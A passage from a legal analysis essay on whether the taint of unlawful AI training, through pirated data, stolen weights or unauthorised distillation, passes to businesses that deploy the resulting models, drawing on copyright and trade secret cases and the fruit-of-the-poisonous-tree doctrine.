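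The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, first decided that an "article" can be intangible, since the Act already treats electronic storage as copying. A downloaded model could therefore be an infringing copy in principle. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's pictures and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". She contrasted them with a memory chip in an earlier case, which had been an infringing copy while it briefly held a copy of a work. What happened during training did not matter if the finished model contained no copy.

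A British business that downloads a model like Stable Diffusion is therefore safe from this kind of claim, even if it knows how the developer trained the model. A business that uses a model on a foreign server has a further defence, because the judge held that accessing a model remotely does not count as importing it. The employer would have both defences, as long as its vendor keeps the model on servers abroad.

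Both parts of the ruling are open to challenge. Latham & Watkins argue that the judge should not have extended the term "article" to files, because retained EU law limits it in this context to physical objects. If they are right, importing model weights over the internet could never infringe sections 22 and 23. Getty wants a finding that Stability infringed, and took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins on what the weights contain, every British business that has a copy of the model will need to consider whether it now has reason to believe that copy is infringing.

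A week after the High Court's ruling, a Munich court took the opposite view of a different model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT would reproduce in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this was a form of copying. It accepted that an EU exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, can cover the assembly of training data, but held that the exception did not cover lyrics that remained in the model. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* criticises the ruling for stretching the idea of reproduction and treating statistical relationships as fixed copies.

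The same court followed this approach in July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose AI system generates music. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also loses some detail but still counts as a copy. It found that Suno had infringed copyright by memorising songs in the model and offering the model to the public, as well as through training and outputs. Neither ruling is final, and OpenAI's appeal was pending that summer, as *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports.

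The Munich approach would put a business that downloads such a model in a worse position than an ordinary receiver. Downloading a file that contains a song copies the song, so the business would itself infringe copyright, and the owner would not have to prove that the business knew the file's history. In Germany a copyright owner can get an injunction against an innocent infringer, though damages require intent or negligence. Using the model only to rank CVs would not help the employer much either, because the model might still contain the lyrics.

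American courts may take a position between those of the London and Munich courts. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) predicts that American courts will find a copy of a work in a model only if it is straightforward to extract that work. Lemley and Cooper think this is the most likely reading of current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the leading cases, though he had no clients at the time of writing. If the prediction is right, a model could contain a copy of one famous novel and no copy of a thousand obscure ones. A business that downloaded it would need a licence or a defence such as fair use for the novel, and would have to run extraction tests to find out which books the model contained copies of.

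The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on generative AI, but one of its advisers published an opinion on 3 November 2026 in a case brought by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher. The company had sued Google over news summaries written by its Gemini chatbot. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary added a pool, with exact dimensions, that the article had never mentioned. The publisher based its claim on a special EU right for press publishers, not on copyright in the articles.

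Advocate General Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He added that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). If the judges agree, fewer models will count as unlawfully built in the EU. But the text of the exception, quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), limits it to lawfully accessible works, so it is little help to a developer that used a pirate library. Szpunar also warned that some of his views on training were provisional.

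In Szpunar's view, a chatbot's answers may repeat facts, but they can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets round a paywall or reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. An employer whose staff put questions to Gemini is only a user, but a company that offers its customers a chatbot that searches the news might count as a provider, even if it bought the underlying model from someone else.

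### Silvaco, Intel and the stolen recipe

The case closest to an ordinary deployer's situation comes from trade secret law. Silvaco Data Systems sold SmartSpice, a program that lets engineers test electronic circuits before building them. In December 2000 it sued a competitor, Circuit Semantics (CSI), alleging that two former Silvaco employees had helped CSI put stolen source code into a rival program, DynaSpice. Silvaco won a judgment against CSI, including an order to stop using the disputed technology. It then sued several of CSI's customers, among them the chip maker Intel.

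Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and change, and a compiler turns it into executable code for a machine to run. Silvaco's secrets were in the source code, but Intel had only the executable code. Silvaco had no evidence that Intel had ever seen the source code, and it was effectively undisputed that nobody could recover it from the executable code. Silvaco replied that both versions contained the same information, so running the executable code meant using the source code.

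California's trade secrets statute applies to anyone who wrongfully acquires, discloses or uses a secret. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp*, a California appeals court held that Intel had done none of these (Rushing, 2010). Presiding Justice Rushing reasoned that a baker who follows a stolen recipe uses it, but a customer who eats the pie does not, even if the customer has heard that the baker stole the recipe. Similarly, a coach who times a race with a stopwatch uses the watch, but not the secret methods used to make it.

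The statute also made Intel liable only if it had knowledge of the secret. Rushing wrote that a thief need not understand stolen code to be liable for taking it. But a defendant must at least possess the information in a form that it could study, pass on or exploit, since "one cannot be said to have stolen something he never had". Intel could not have used DynaSpice to write or improve its own software.

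The court also gave a policy reason. If running a program counted as using its source code, every buyer of software would risk liability whenever someone later accused the developer of theft. Companies might then buy less software, and a business could suppress a competitor by threatening to sue the competitor's customers. Intel had bought DynaSpice without any sign of trouble and had probably begun to rely on it before learning of Silvaco's accusations, which CSI denied. The court was unwilling to make customers stop using a program as soon as anyone made such an accusation, however much stopping would harm their business. Even the eventual judgment against CSI left it unclear whether customers had to stop using DynaSpice, because it let CSI go on selling the program after removing the stolen parts.

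This reasoning protects the employer well. The employer has never seen the model developer's training data or code, it relied on the system before the newspaper story appeared, and it can't tell whether the story is right. The court also rejected Silvaco's conversion claim against Intel, holding that California's statute replaces other civil claims based on the theft of a trade secret. An owner in California therefore can't avoid the pie analogy by calling the secret stolen property.

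In another lawsuit, Silvaco sued Cypress Semiconductor over the same software. Proskauer's *Cypress Semiconductor Corp. v. Superior Court, 163 Cal. App. 4th 575 (2008)* recounts that a former employee had put Silvaco's secrets into the software in late 1998. California allows three years to sue for the misuse of a trade secret. The appeals court held that this period starts to run against a customer when the owner has any reason to suspect that the customer knows, or should know, about the secret. The customer's state of mind does not affect the deadline. A developer that writes to a thief's customers therefore makes it harder for them to plead ignorance, but also limits how long it can wait before suing them.

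Sunstein's *overzealous trade secret plaintiff gets his just desserts* sums up *Silvaco* as allowing the customer to eat the pie without fear. That slightly overstates the customer's safety outside California. In *ClearOne v. Chiang* (2007), a federal court in Utah let a claim proceed against Biamp, a company that had licensed executable code from a business run by people accused of stealing it. The court thought it enough that Biamp knew, or should have known, where the code came from. A federal court in Massachusetts had said in 1993 that a company can misuse a trade secret by running a program it doesn't understand. Rushing replied that the *ClearOne* court had confused knowing a secret with knowing that someone stole it, and that Massachusetts had not adopted the uniform statute on which California's is based.

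The facts of *ClearOne* suggest a better reason for treating Biamp more strictly than Intel. Biamp distributed the code to its own customers, whereas Intel only ran the program. A company that sells a product built on stolen code can profit from the theft with each sale, and it is usually better placed than its customers to question the supplier.

A more basic objection to *Silvaco* is that its rule protects even customers who know the code was stolen, as long as they receive only the finished program. If the thief then goes bankrupt, the owner may recover nothing while those customers keep the benefit. This problem was easy to overlook because Intel was innocent. The court could have protected innocent buyers by excusing customers only until they had reliable evidence of the theft.

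### Rules that follow the finished product

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines "infringing goods" as goods whose design, functioning, production or marketing benefits significantly from a trade secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. A business that makes or sells these goods, or imports or stores them for sale, is using the secret unlawfully if it knew, or ought to have known, about the earlier wrong. It need not possess the secret. In the pie analogy, a shop that resells the pies can be liable once it should have known that the recipe was stolen.

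The diner is still not liable, because the Directive's list doesn't include using the goods. Suppose the CV-screening vendor built its product on a model whose developer had stolen a rival's training methods. The vendor could be liable for selling the product in Europe, but the employer could keep using it unless the vendor had to withdraw it. The vendor might argue that software delivered over the internet is not "goods", a term the Directive doesn't define.

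Under the Directive, if a business had no reason to know about the theft when it began using a secret, a court may also let it pay compensation instead of ordering it to stop, provided that stopping would cause disproportionate harm and payment would reasonably satisfy the owner. The payment cannot exceed what a licence would have cost. Like the French rule on stolen goods, this divides the loss between two innocent parties, but here the business pays to keep using the secret.

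US patent law is stricter on users. Since the late 1980s, importing, selling or using a product in the United States has infringed a US patent if the maker used the patented process to produce it, even abroad. The patent owner usually cannot recover damages for what an innocent user did before the user received notice. The rule does not apply if later processes materially change the product, or if the product becomes a trivial part of another product. So if a developer trained a model overseas using a method patented in the United States, an American customer might infringe the patent just by running the model.

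That customer would still have a good argument that a model is not a product of this kind. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the federal appeals court for patent cases held that the rule covers manufactured goods and not information, such as research results. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the same court held that the US trade commission, which can block unlawful imports, has power only over physical "articles" and not over digital data sent into the country electronically. A company that ships a server with a model installed could therefore face an import ban that it would avoid by sending the same file over the internet. In *Getty*, by contrast, the High Court decided that an "article" need not be physical.

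### Stolen weights

The case for treating a model like stolen goods is clearest when the weights themselves were stolen, because the deployer uses the very thing the thief took. Even then, ordinary property offences may not apply. If an engineer takes a developer's hard drive, the drive is stolen goods, but weights copied onto the engineer's own drive may not be, because the English case *Oxford v Moss* held that confidential information is not property that can be stolen. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), where a Goldman Sachs programmer had copied the bank's trading software before leaving, a US appeals court held that source code sent over the internet was not "goods" under the federal law on stolen property.

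Federal law has a separate receiving offence for trade secrets, though. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to receive, buy or possess a trade secret knowing that it was stolen, if the person also intends to benefit someone other than the owner and knows or intends that this will harm the owner. Owners can also sue under federal law if a business used a secret that it knew, or had reason to know, was stolen.

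Intel's defence would be weak for a deployer that downloads stolen weights. Someone who had a copy of DynaSpice still could not learn its secrets. Weights are as unreadable to a person as executable code, but anyone who has the file can exploit them by running the model, so the numbers themselves are the valuable secret. Rushing acknowledged that a case in which the executable code was itself the secret would raise difficult questions, and stolen weights would be such a case. Running downloaded weights is therefore much more like holding the recipe than just eating the pie, because the file is both the secret and the product.

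A deployer that sends questions to a stolen model on someone else's server is in Intel's position, because it never holds the weights. Under *Silvaco*, it would not be liable for using the secret, even if it knew about the theft. The CV-screening vendor would be liable if it knowingly ran stolen weights on its own servers, but the employer would not. If the vendor instead installed a locked copy of the model on the employer's machines, the employer would possess the file but could not exploit it freely, and a court could reasonably decide either way on the employer's liability.

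If an organisation deploys downloaded weights with no reason to know they were stolen, that use is not wrongful under the federal civil statute, but any use after it gets reliable notice of the theft may be. In exceptional circumstances, a judge can let the organisation keep using the model if it pays a reasonable royalty. A hospital that had built its scheduling around the model would have a better case for this than a business that could easily switch to another.

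The analogy with stolen goods also fails if the thief publishes the weights. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of LLaMA, a language model Meta had shared only with approved researchers, on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Unlike stolen goods, which remain stolen however many people handle them, a trade secret loses its protection once it is widely known. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to uphold an order against republishing a program for unlocking DVDs because the program had already spread so widely online. A deployer that downloads leaked weights on the day they appear therefore takes a much greater risk than one that does so a year later. The developer might still claim copyright in the weights, but it is doubtful whether US law protects numbers that no human chose.

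### Models made by unauthorised distillation

Distillation uses only the older model's answers, so nobody has to take its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It alleged they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made similar allegations about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, so businesses around the world can download them.

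It is unclear what legal wrong distillation involves. Developers' terms of service usually forbid customers to train competing models on the original model's answers, so the clearest claim is for breach of contract. But a contract generally binds only its parties, and a company that later downloads the distilled model never agreed to those terms. Copyright gives the original developer little protection in the United States, because courts there require a human author and most answers have none. If the new developer used false identities to get round a ban, it may also have broken computer misuse laws, but a later user of the model would not have taken part in that.

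Trade secret law is the most promising way to hold the deployer liable, but it has two difficulties. A developer sends its model's answers to any customer who pays, so no single answer is secret. American law also permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) helps with the first difficulty. A company had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website that anyone could search. The federal appeals court held that taking so many quotes could be an improper way to acquire the secret database behind them, even though each quote was public. By analogy, 16 million answers obtained through fake accounts might reveal something secret about a model that a few hundred would not.

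Even if that argument succeeds against the developer, its customer has a good reply, because the distilled model contains none of the original model's weights. The new developer is like a baker who visited a rival's shop thousands of times under false names, worked out a similar recipe from the taste and published it. A business that downloads the distilled model has the second baker's recipe. A claimant would need to show that the distilled model still contains the original developer's secret, which will be harder the more other data and training the new developer added. A business that only uses the model remotely is safer still, because it receives only the model's outputs.

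European law could be less favourable to companies that sell products built on distilled models. The Trade Secrets Directive permits reverse engineering only by someone with no valid legal duty to limit it, so a ban in the terms of service may matter more than in the United States. If a court found that the distillation had unlawfully acquired a secret, a CV-screening product built on the resulting model might count as "infringing goods", because a product need only benefit significantly from the secret to qualify. The vendor would then be liable if it ought to have known, but an employer that only used the product would not be.

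Notice would be hard to judge in these cases. The *Silvaco* court thought evidence like a competitor's public accusation was too weak to require a customer to stop. Asking a model who made it also proves little, because it may name another company simply because its training data included web pages that quote that company's chatbot. A deployer would learn more from a court's findings, or from the developer's own account of where its training data came from.

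Legislators could avoid these problems by banning models by country of origin. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China. Deployers would find such a rule easier to follow than one that depended on how each model was made. But it would forbid them to use models from Chinese developers that had distilled nothing, and allow them to use a model that an American company had built in the way Anthropic complained about.

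## Should the taint of unlawful training pass to later uses, as with illegally obtained evidence?

Rules on stolen goods rarely apply to deployers, because a model is a new file and not the books or records used to train it. American criminal courts face a similar problem when police break the law to get evidence. If officers search a house unlawfully and find an address book that leads them to a witness, a court may refuse to hear the witness's testimony. Lawyers call this effect of an earlier wrong on something derived from it "taint". If taint worked the same way for AI, the employer could lose its CV-screening system because of what the model's developer did in training, even if nobody showed that the model contained a single page of the pirated books.

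### The exclusionary rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In 1914 the Supreme Court held that federal prosecutors may not use evidence that federal officers obtained by violating the amendment, and in 1961 it extended this exclusionary rule to the states.

The rule also covers evidence that officers find indirectly. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co., Inc. v. United States* (1920), federal agents arrested the owners of a lumber company and, while the owners were in custody, took all the papers from its office. A judge made the government return the papers, but the government kept copies and used what it had learned to subpoena the originals. Justice Holmes refused to allow this, writing that evidence the government acquires in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all". Landynski's *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United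 States* recounts that Justice Frankfurter later named the doctrine the "fruit of the poisonous tree" in *Nardone v. United States* (1939), a wiretapping case.

*Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) shows how far the taint extends. Federal agents broke into James Wah Toy's laundry and unlawfully arrested him. He told them about a dealer, and they went to the dealer and found heroin. The Court held that prosecutors could use neither Toy's words nor the heroin against him. But they could use a statement by a second suspect, Wong Sun, who had been released after an unlawful arrest and came back several days later to talk. By then the taint had dissipated, Landynski writes in *Wong Sun v. United States*. Prosecutors could also use the heroin against Wong Sun, because the agents had not invaded his privacy to find it. By analogy, an applicant rejected by the CV-screening system could not complain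 about the pirated books, because only the books' owners suffered that wrong.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Elkins v. United States* (1960), Justice Stewart gave two reasons for excluding unlawfully obtained evidence: it removes the incentive to search unlawfully, and it keeps judges from becoming accomplices in the officers' disobedience. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, had described the main cost of exclusion in 1926: "The criminal is to go free because the constable has blundered." The Court now relies mainly on deterrence. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that exclusion applies only where its deterrent benefits outweigh its substantial social costs.

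Courts accepted that drawback partly because other remedies had failed. Police forces seldom disciplined officers whose excesses led to convictions, and suits for damages rarely hurt them, according to the encyclopedia article *Exclusionary Rule*. Copyright owners are in a better position against a large AI developer, as Anthropic's settlement with authors shows, so they have less need for a rule that also restricts the developer's customers, unless the developer is bankrupt, is beyond the reach of the courts or has hidden its training data well.

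### Four limits, applied to a model's history

American courts admit some evidence despite an earlier illegality. In *Strieff*, Justice Thomas listed three exceptions to the exclusionary rule that depend on the causal link between the illegality and the evidence. A fourth exception applies when officers acted in good faith.

Under the independent source doctrine, prosecutors can use evidence that officers also acquired by a separate, lawful route. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents entered a Boston warehouse unlawfully and saw bales of marijuana. They then got a warrant without telling the judge about the entry. The Court held that the marijuana was admissible only if the unlawful entry had not prompted the agents to seek the warrant. The closest equivalent for AI is training a new model from scratch on lawfully obtained data. But it would not be fully independent if the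 developer used the old model to choose, label or write the training data.

Evidence is also admissible if the police would inevitably have found it. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a suspect led police to a murdered girl's body after an officer had improperly questioned him, but some 200 volunteers were already searching and would soon have reached the place. A developer might similarly argue that its model would be just as good without the pirated books. It could test this by comparing two smaller models, one trained with the books and one without. An argument that the developer would have bought the books anyway would be less convincing, because most developers could say so afterwards and Judge Alsup held in *Bartz* that a later purchase does not cure earlier piracy.

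Under the attenuation exception, courts can admit evidence that has only a remote connection to the illegality. In *Strieff*, a detective stopped a man leaving a suspected drug house without adequate grounds, learned that the man had an outstanding traffic warrant, arrested him and found methamphetamine. The Court considered how much time had passed between the stop and the discovery of the drugs, what had happened in between and how flagrant the misconduct was. Only minutes had passed, but the Court admitted the drugs because the warrant was valid and older than the stop, and the detective had been at most negligent. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the detective had found the warrant only by exploiting his illegal stop.

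For a model, the time since training matters little if the weights have not changed. Later training might be an intervening event, particularly if it supplies the ability that the deployer uses. If the vendor fine-tuned the model on a million licensed CVs, the novels may have little to do with how it ranks nurses. A developer can also try "machine unlearning", adjusting a trained model to behave as though particular data had never been in its training set. This would break the connection more directly, although outsiders may struggle to check that it has worked. A developer that misread a licence would have a better case on flagrancy than one that knowingly downloaded a pirate library.

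The good-faith exception dates from *United States v. Leon* (1984). It applies when officers search in "objectively reasonable reliance" on something like a warrant that later proves defective, as the Congressional Research Service's *Herring v. United States* explains. The Court has since extended it to officers who relied on a statute or on mistaken computer records. After *Herring* (2009), only the officers' culpability seems to matter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Davis v. United States*.

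A deployer might rely on the developer's written promise that its data was lawful, or on a court ruling that training was fair use. The ruling would be better evidence of good faith, because the developer has an interest in making the sale. In *Davis* (2011), however, the officers had followed binding precedent, and no binding American precedent yet approves training generative AI. If the employer read about the pirated books and chose not to ask the vendor about them, it could hardly claim good faith in continuing to use the system.

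### When somebody else broke the law

All four exceptions help officials who benefit from a wrong by their own side. Most deployers have not broken the law themselves, and their only connection with those who did is buying from them. Even in *Silverthorne*, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that the government had not gained its knowledge "through the wrongful act of a stranger", because it had planned the seizure or at least approved it afterwards.

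A year later the Court considered evidence that a private party had wrongfully taken. J. C. McDowell ran the natural gas business of an energy group, which dismissed him in 1920 for alleged fraud. Its representatives took over his Pittsburgh office and put detectives in charge. While they were there, someone blew open two safes and forced open his desk. The company took his private papers and later gave some to the Justice Department, which wanted to prosecute him. The trial judge found that no federal official had been involved, but ordered the government to return the papers, reasoning that it should not use stolen property once the owner had asked for it back.

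In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order. Justice Day reasoned that the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, which had taken no part in the theft and had learned of it months afterwards. McDowell could still sue the people who took his papers. His lawyers had argued that a receiver of stolen goods, even a prosecutor, has no better right to them than the thief. Justices Brandeis and Holmes dissented, noting that the government had kept the papers knowing they were stolen.

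The arm's-length deployer resembles the government in *Burdeau*. The employer had no part in the copying, learned of it only afterwards and is using what it received for its own purposes. If prosecutors may use stolen papers to prosecute their owner, it would be odd to forbid an employer to rank CVs with a model that may not even contain the stolen text. However, *Burdeau* decided what the Constitution requires of the government, and a legislature could still regulate private companies more strictly.

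For nearly half a century, federal prosecutors could use evidence that state police had seized unlawfully. Lawyers called this the "silver platter" doctrine because state officers handed over the evidence. In *Elkins*, Oregon police searched a man's home for obscene films and instead found equipment for tapping telephones. State judges held the search unlawful, but federal officers took the equipment from the bank where the state had stored it and used it to prosecute him. The trial judge allowed this because federal agents had not known of the search until they read about it in the newspaper.

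The Supreme Court ended the practice. It had already held in 1949 that unreasonable searches by state officers violated the Constitution too. Justice Stewart wrote that it makes no difference to the victim whether a state or a federal officer breaks down the door. He also worried that the doctrine tacitly encouraged federal officers to leave unlawful searches to their state colleagues.

Before *Elkins*, the doctrine never protected federal officers who took part in the search. In *Byars v. United States* (1927), a federal agent had joined a search by local police, and the Court treated it as though he had carried it out alone. In *Gambino v. United States* (1927), the Court excluded alcohol that New York troopers had seized from a car without federal help, because the troopers had acted "solely on behalf of the United States".

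A deployer that commissions unlawful work is like the federal officers in those cases. If the employer orders a model trained on a competitor's stolen recruitment files, the developer takes the files for the employer's benefit, just as the troopers seized the alcohol for federal prosecutors. A long-standing customer with a large budget is harder to classify. It may never request anything unlawful, yet place orders that the developer can meet on time and at the agreed price only by copying without permission. Justice Stewart's concern about tacit encouragement applies well to this customer, though the employer in the CV example is too small to influence a developer in this way.

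*Elkins* also suggests that excluding a third party can deter the wrongdoer. Federal prosecutors lost the evidence in the hope that state officers would have less reason to break the law. This works only if the wrongdoer cares about the third party's loss. The Court does not exclude evidence when the mistake was a legislature's, because legislatures "do not respond to the incentive of suppression", according to Justia's *Why Suppress Illegally Obtained Evidence?* (2011). In *United States v. Janis* (1976), it also let federal tax authorities use evidence that state officers had seized unconstitutionally, as Justia's *Narrowing Application of the Exclusionary Rule* recounts. The Court thought that local police hoping for a criminal conviction would care little about a federal tax claim.

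A developer, by contrast, cares whether customers can use its model, because they pay for it. Making customers stop using it could deter unlawful training more effectively than excluding evidence deters some police misconduct. But some of the harm would fall on the customers. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore ridiculed exclusion for letting one lawbreaker go free to teach another a lesson. Stopping the employer from using the model would be harder to defend than exclusion in one respect, because the employer has broken no law.

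### Does exclusion deter police?

Justice Stewart admitted in *Elkins* that nobody had statistics showing that people suffered fewer unlawful searches in states with the exclusionary rule, and he doubted that anyone could ever collect them. He relied instead on the experience of the FBI, which had worked under the rule for decades without becoming ineffective, and of California, whose attorney general had praised the rule's effect on police training after the state adopted it in 1955.

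Researchers tried to measure deterrence better after the rule was applied nationwide in 1961. Dallin Oaks, a law professor at the University of Chicago, compared arrests and convictions in Cincinnati before and after the change. His 1970 study found little sign that the police had altered their behaviour, but he concluded that his data could neither prove nor disprove deterrence. Bradley Canon, a political scientist, soon reported larger changes in some other cities. The Supreme Court reviewed this research in *Janis* and considered every study flawed.

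Interviews gave a more favourable picture. In a study published in 1987, 26 Chicago narcotics officers told Myron Orfield that losing evidence in court had taught them the law and led them to use warrants more often. But in later research, Orfield found that Chicago judges, prosecutors and public defenders believed officers often lied to avoid exclusion. A developer facing the loss of its customers would have a similar motive to falsify its training records.

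In 2003, Raymond Atkins and Paul Rubin compared crime figures in states that had to adopt the exclusionary rule in 1961 with those in states that already had it. They estimated that the rule raised crime by between 3.9% for larceny and 18% for assault. If they are right, the rule changed what police did, but the figures cannot show whether officers only gave up unlawful searches or also became more cautious about lawful ones. The estimates are also uncertain because crime was rising for many other reasons in the 1960s and the reported figures were unreliable.

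Jon Gould and Stephen Mastrofski studied 115 searches recorded by observers who accompanied police in an American city, and judged about 30% of them unconstitutional. Few of the unconstitutional searches came before a judge, because most led to no arrest or charge. Justice Jackson had already argued in a 1949 dissent that exclusion can do nothing about a search that finds no evidence.

The research therefore gives only weak support for claims about deterrence in either direction. It also may not apply to AI developers, whose incentives differ from those of police officers. An officer who searches an innocent person loses nothing under the exclusionary rule, because there is no evidence to exclude. A developer that trains a model unlawfully nearly always wants to sell it, and so would lose something if the model were barred from use. Companies may also weigh expected losses more carefully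 than an officer on patrol does. But both can hope that nobody will find out, and a training set is easier to hide than a search that the victim saw.

### How far intellectual property law follows the taint

A similar problem arises in intellectual property law when someone infringes a right while making a product that does not itself infringe, such as when a scientist uses a patented microscope without permission to discover a drug. Lemley (2017), in *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law*, showed that American courts extend the taint to such products most in trade secret cases, less in patent cases, and hardly at all in copyright cases.

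In trade secret law, a company can be liable for a product that contains none of the secret. In *Smith v. Dravo Corp.* (1953), a company learned another firm's secrets while negotiating to buy the firm, then entered the market itself. It had used the firm's confidential patent applications partly to work out how to make its own product different, and the court held it liable for that use too. Courts also issue "head-start" injunctions. If a thief gets to market a year early with a stolen secret, a judge can bar the thief's product for a year, even after the secret has become public.

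The taint of a stolen secret can pass to a buyer. Lemley cites *Hallmark Cards v. Monitor Clipper Partners* (2014), in which an appeals court let the owner recover separately from the company that sold its secrets and from the company that bought and used them. He treats *Silvaco*, which protected customers who had only the finished program, as a limit on this approach.

Patent owners generally cannot stop the sale of a product that does not infringe, even if its maker infringed during research. They sometimes seek "reach-through royalties", a share of the value of the later product. The law on these royalties is unclear, but the sums can be large. In 2012 a jury awarded Monsanto $1 billion because DuPont had used Monsanto's patented soybeans in research, although DuPont had not yet sold any product of that research.

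In copyright, courts refuse to block a finished work that contains none of the original, even if its maker copied the original along the way. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court allowed a company to copy Sega's game code to learn how to write compatible games. Courts rule differently if protected material remains in the new work and cannot easily be separated. The author of an unauthorised *Rocky* sequel, for instance, had no rights even in the parts he had invented. The legal status of a model trained on pirated books therefore depends on whether it still contains them, which the London and Munich courts disagreed about.

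Lemley proposes three factors for deciding when the taint should reach a later product: whether the infringer acted deliberately, how hard the infringement is to detect, and how much value the later product adds. He thinks these factors largely justify the broad rule for trade secrets, because people usually steal secrets knowingly and use them out of public view.

He wrote about companies that both infringe and make the later product, so applying his factors to deployers takes some adaptation:

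- *Mental state.* Lemley reasons that punishment deters only people who choose to infringe, while punishing accidents also discourages lawful business. This favours the employer before it reads the newspaper story. It counts strongly against a deployer that orders a model built on stolen files.
- *Difficulty of detection.* Developers rarely publish full lists of their training data, so much unlawful copying may go unnoticed. This supports stronger remedies, but mainly against developers. Once an owner has found the copying and can sue the developer, pursuing thousands of customers adds little. Lemley also warns against extending the taint merely because an owner thinks the ordinary damages are too low.
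- *Value added.* A general-purpose model does far more than reproduce any one book, and a hospital or employer adds its own data and work. Lemley would let owners recover the value that they contributed, but not stop the sale of a product that adds much more. A deployer has a weaker case if its model merely replaces the service whose data the developer copied.

Overall, the factors favour taking no action against an arm's-length deployer, and perhaps having the developer pay owners a share of what it earns from that deployer. They support stopping a deployer from using a system it commissioned as a cheap substitute for a competitor's product.

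### A presumption against models built on other models

Lemley wrote before developers routinely trained models on the output of other models. Suppose a developer trains one model on pirated novels, has it write millions of new stories, removes any that resemble the originals too closely and trains a second model only on the rest. An American copyright owner must normally prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar. A novelist suing over the second model may be unable to prove either. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) call this "copyright laundering" in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* and want courts to adapt the fruit of the poisonous tree doctrine to prevent it.

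The proposal would apply only after a court has decided that a developer infringed copyright in training a model and had no defence such as fair use. The copyright owner must then show that another model is "principally derived" from the first. A model would qualify if its developer started from the first model's weights, distilled the first model, or used its output for a material part of the training data. If only one component of a larger system came from the first model, only that component would be tainted.

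The court would then presume that the later model is tainted, and its developer would have to prove otherwise on the balance of probabilities. Mukherjee and Chang justify this by pointing out that only the developer has the records. US patent law already does something similar when an owner cannot discover how a rival made a product. The developer could rebut the presumption in two ways, which they compare to the independent source and attenuation exceptions:

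- It could show that the model has a clean lineage, by producing a "Provenance Packet" with lists of its training data, licences and the history of its weights.
- It could show that it has removed the taint, either by retraining on clean data or by unlearning. Independent experts would have to test the result, because merely filtering the first model's output would not be enough.

If the developer failed, a judge would choose a remedy to suit the harm. The judge could order the developer to disable a tainted component, keep the model off the market for as long as lawful development would have taken, or pay royalties. The judge would order a model destroyed only in exceptional cases, such as wilful and continuing infringement.

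Mukherjee and Chang think Lemley's factors are unworkable for such chains of models. They argue that intent is spread across many people and automated steps, that nobody can reliably detect one book's influence in a model several generations later, and that nobody can measure how much the book contributed. The last objection is persuasive, but the other two are less so, because a company still decides to distil a particular model, often in writing, and Lemley counts difficulty of detection as a reason to extend the taint. Courts could use Mukherjee and Chang's presumption to deal with missing evidence and Lemley's factors to choose the remedy.

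They expect critics to say that the presumption would discourage innovation. They reply that it would make developers pay costs they now impose on copyright owners, and that developers would switch to lawful data, much as licensed streaming grew after courts shut down the file-sharing service Napster. They also accept that large companies could absorb record-keeping costs more easily than small ones, but argue that replacing single components would be cheaper than rebuilding whole models, and that today's legal uncertainty may already harm small developers more. The Napster comparison only partly supports the prediction that developers would switch to lawful data, because a few record companies controlled most popular music, while millions of people own the rights to text on the internet.

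Another objection is that the presumption would undermine fair use, since courts normally consider what the defendant finally made. Mukherjee and Chang answer that courts would still decide fair use in the ordinary way each time a developer trained on human work, and that a model whose training was fair use would pass on no taint. But they concede that a valuable new purpose further down the chain could not cure the original infringement. This departs from cases like *Sega*, where the new product helped justify the copying.

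Few models would currently meet the starting condition. Mukherjee and Chang's main example is ROSS, which has since lost on appeal, but its search engine generated no text on which others could train. Anthropic settled, so no final judgment found its models unlawful. The proposal would give developers another reason to settle, because a judgment against one model would endanger all the models derived from it.

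The proposal targets developers, but it would also allow lawsuits against those who deploy a tainted model commercially. Its main justification does not apply to customers, who have no better access to training records than the copyright owner does. A claimant would also need to show a separate infringing act in the United States, such as copying or distributing the model, and the employer does neither. Mukherjee and Chang would let judges reduce damages for innocent infringers and consider how much those infringers had come to rely on the model.

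### Orders to delete models

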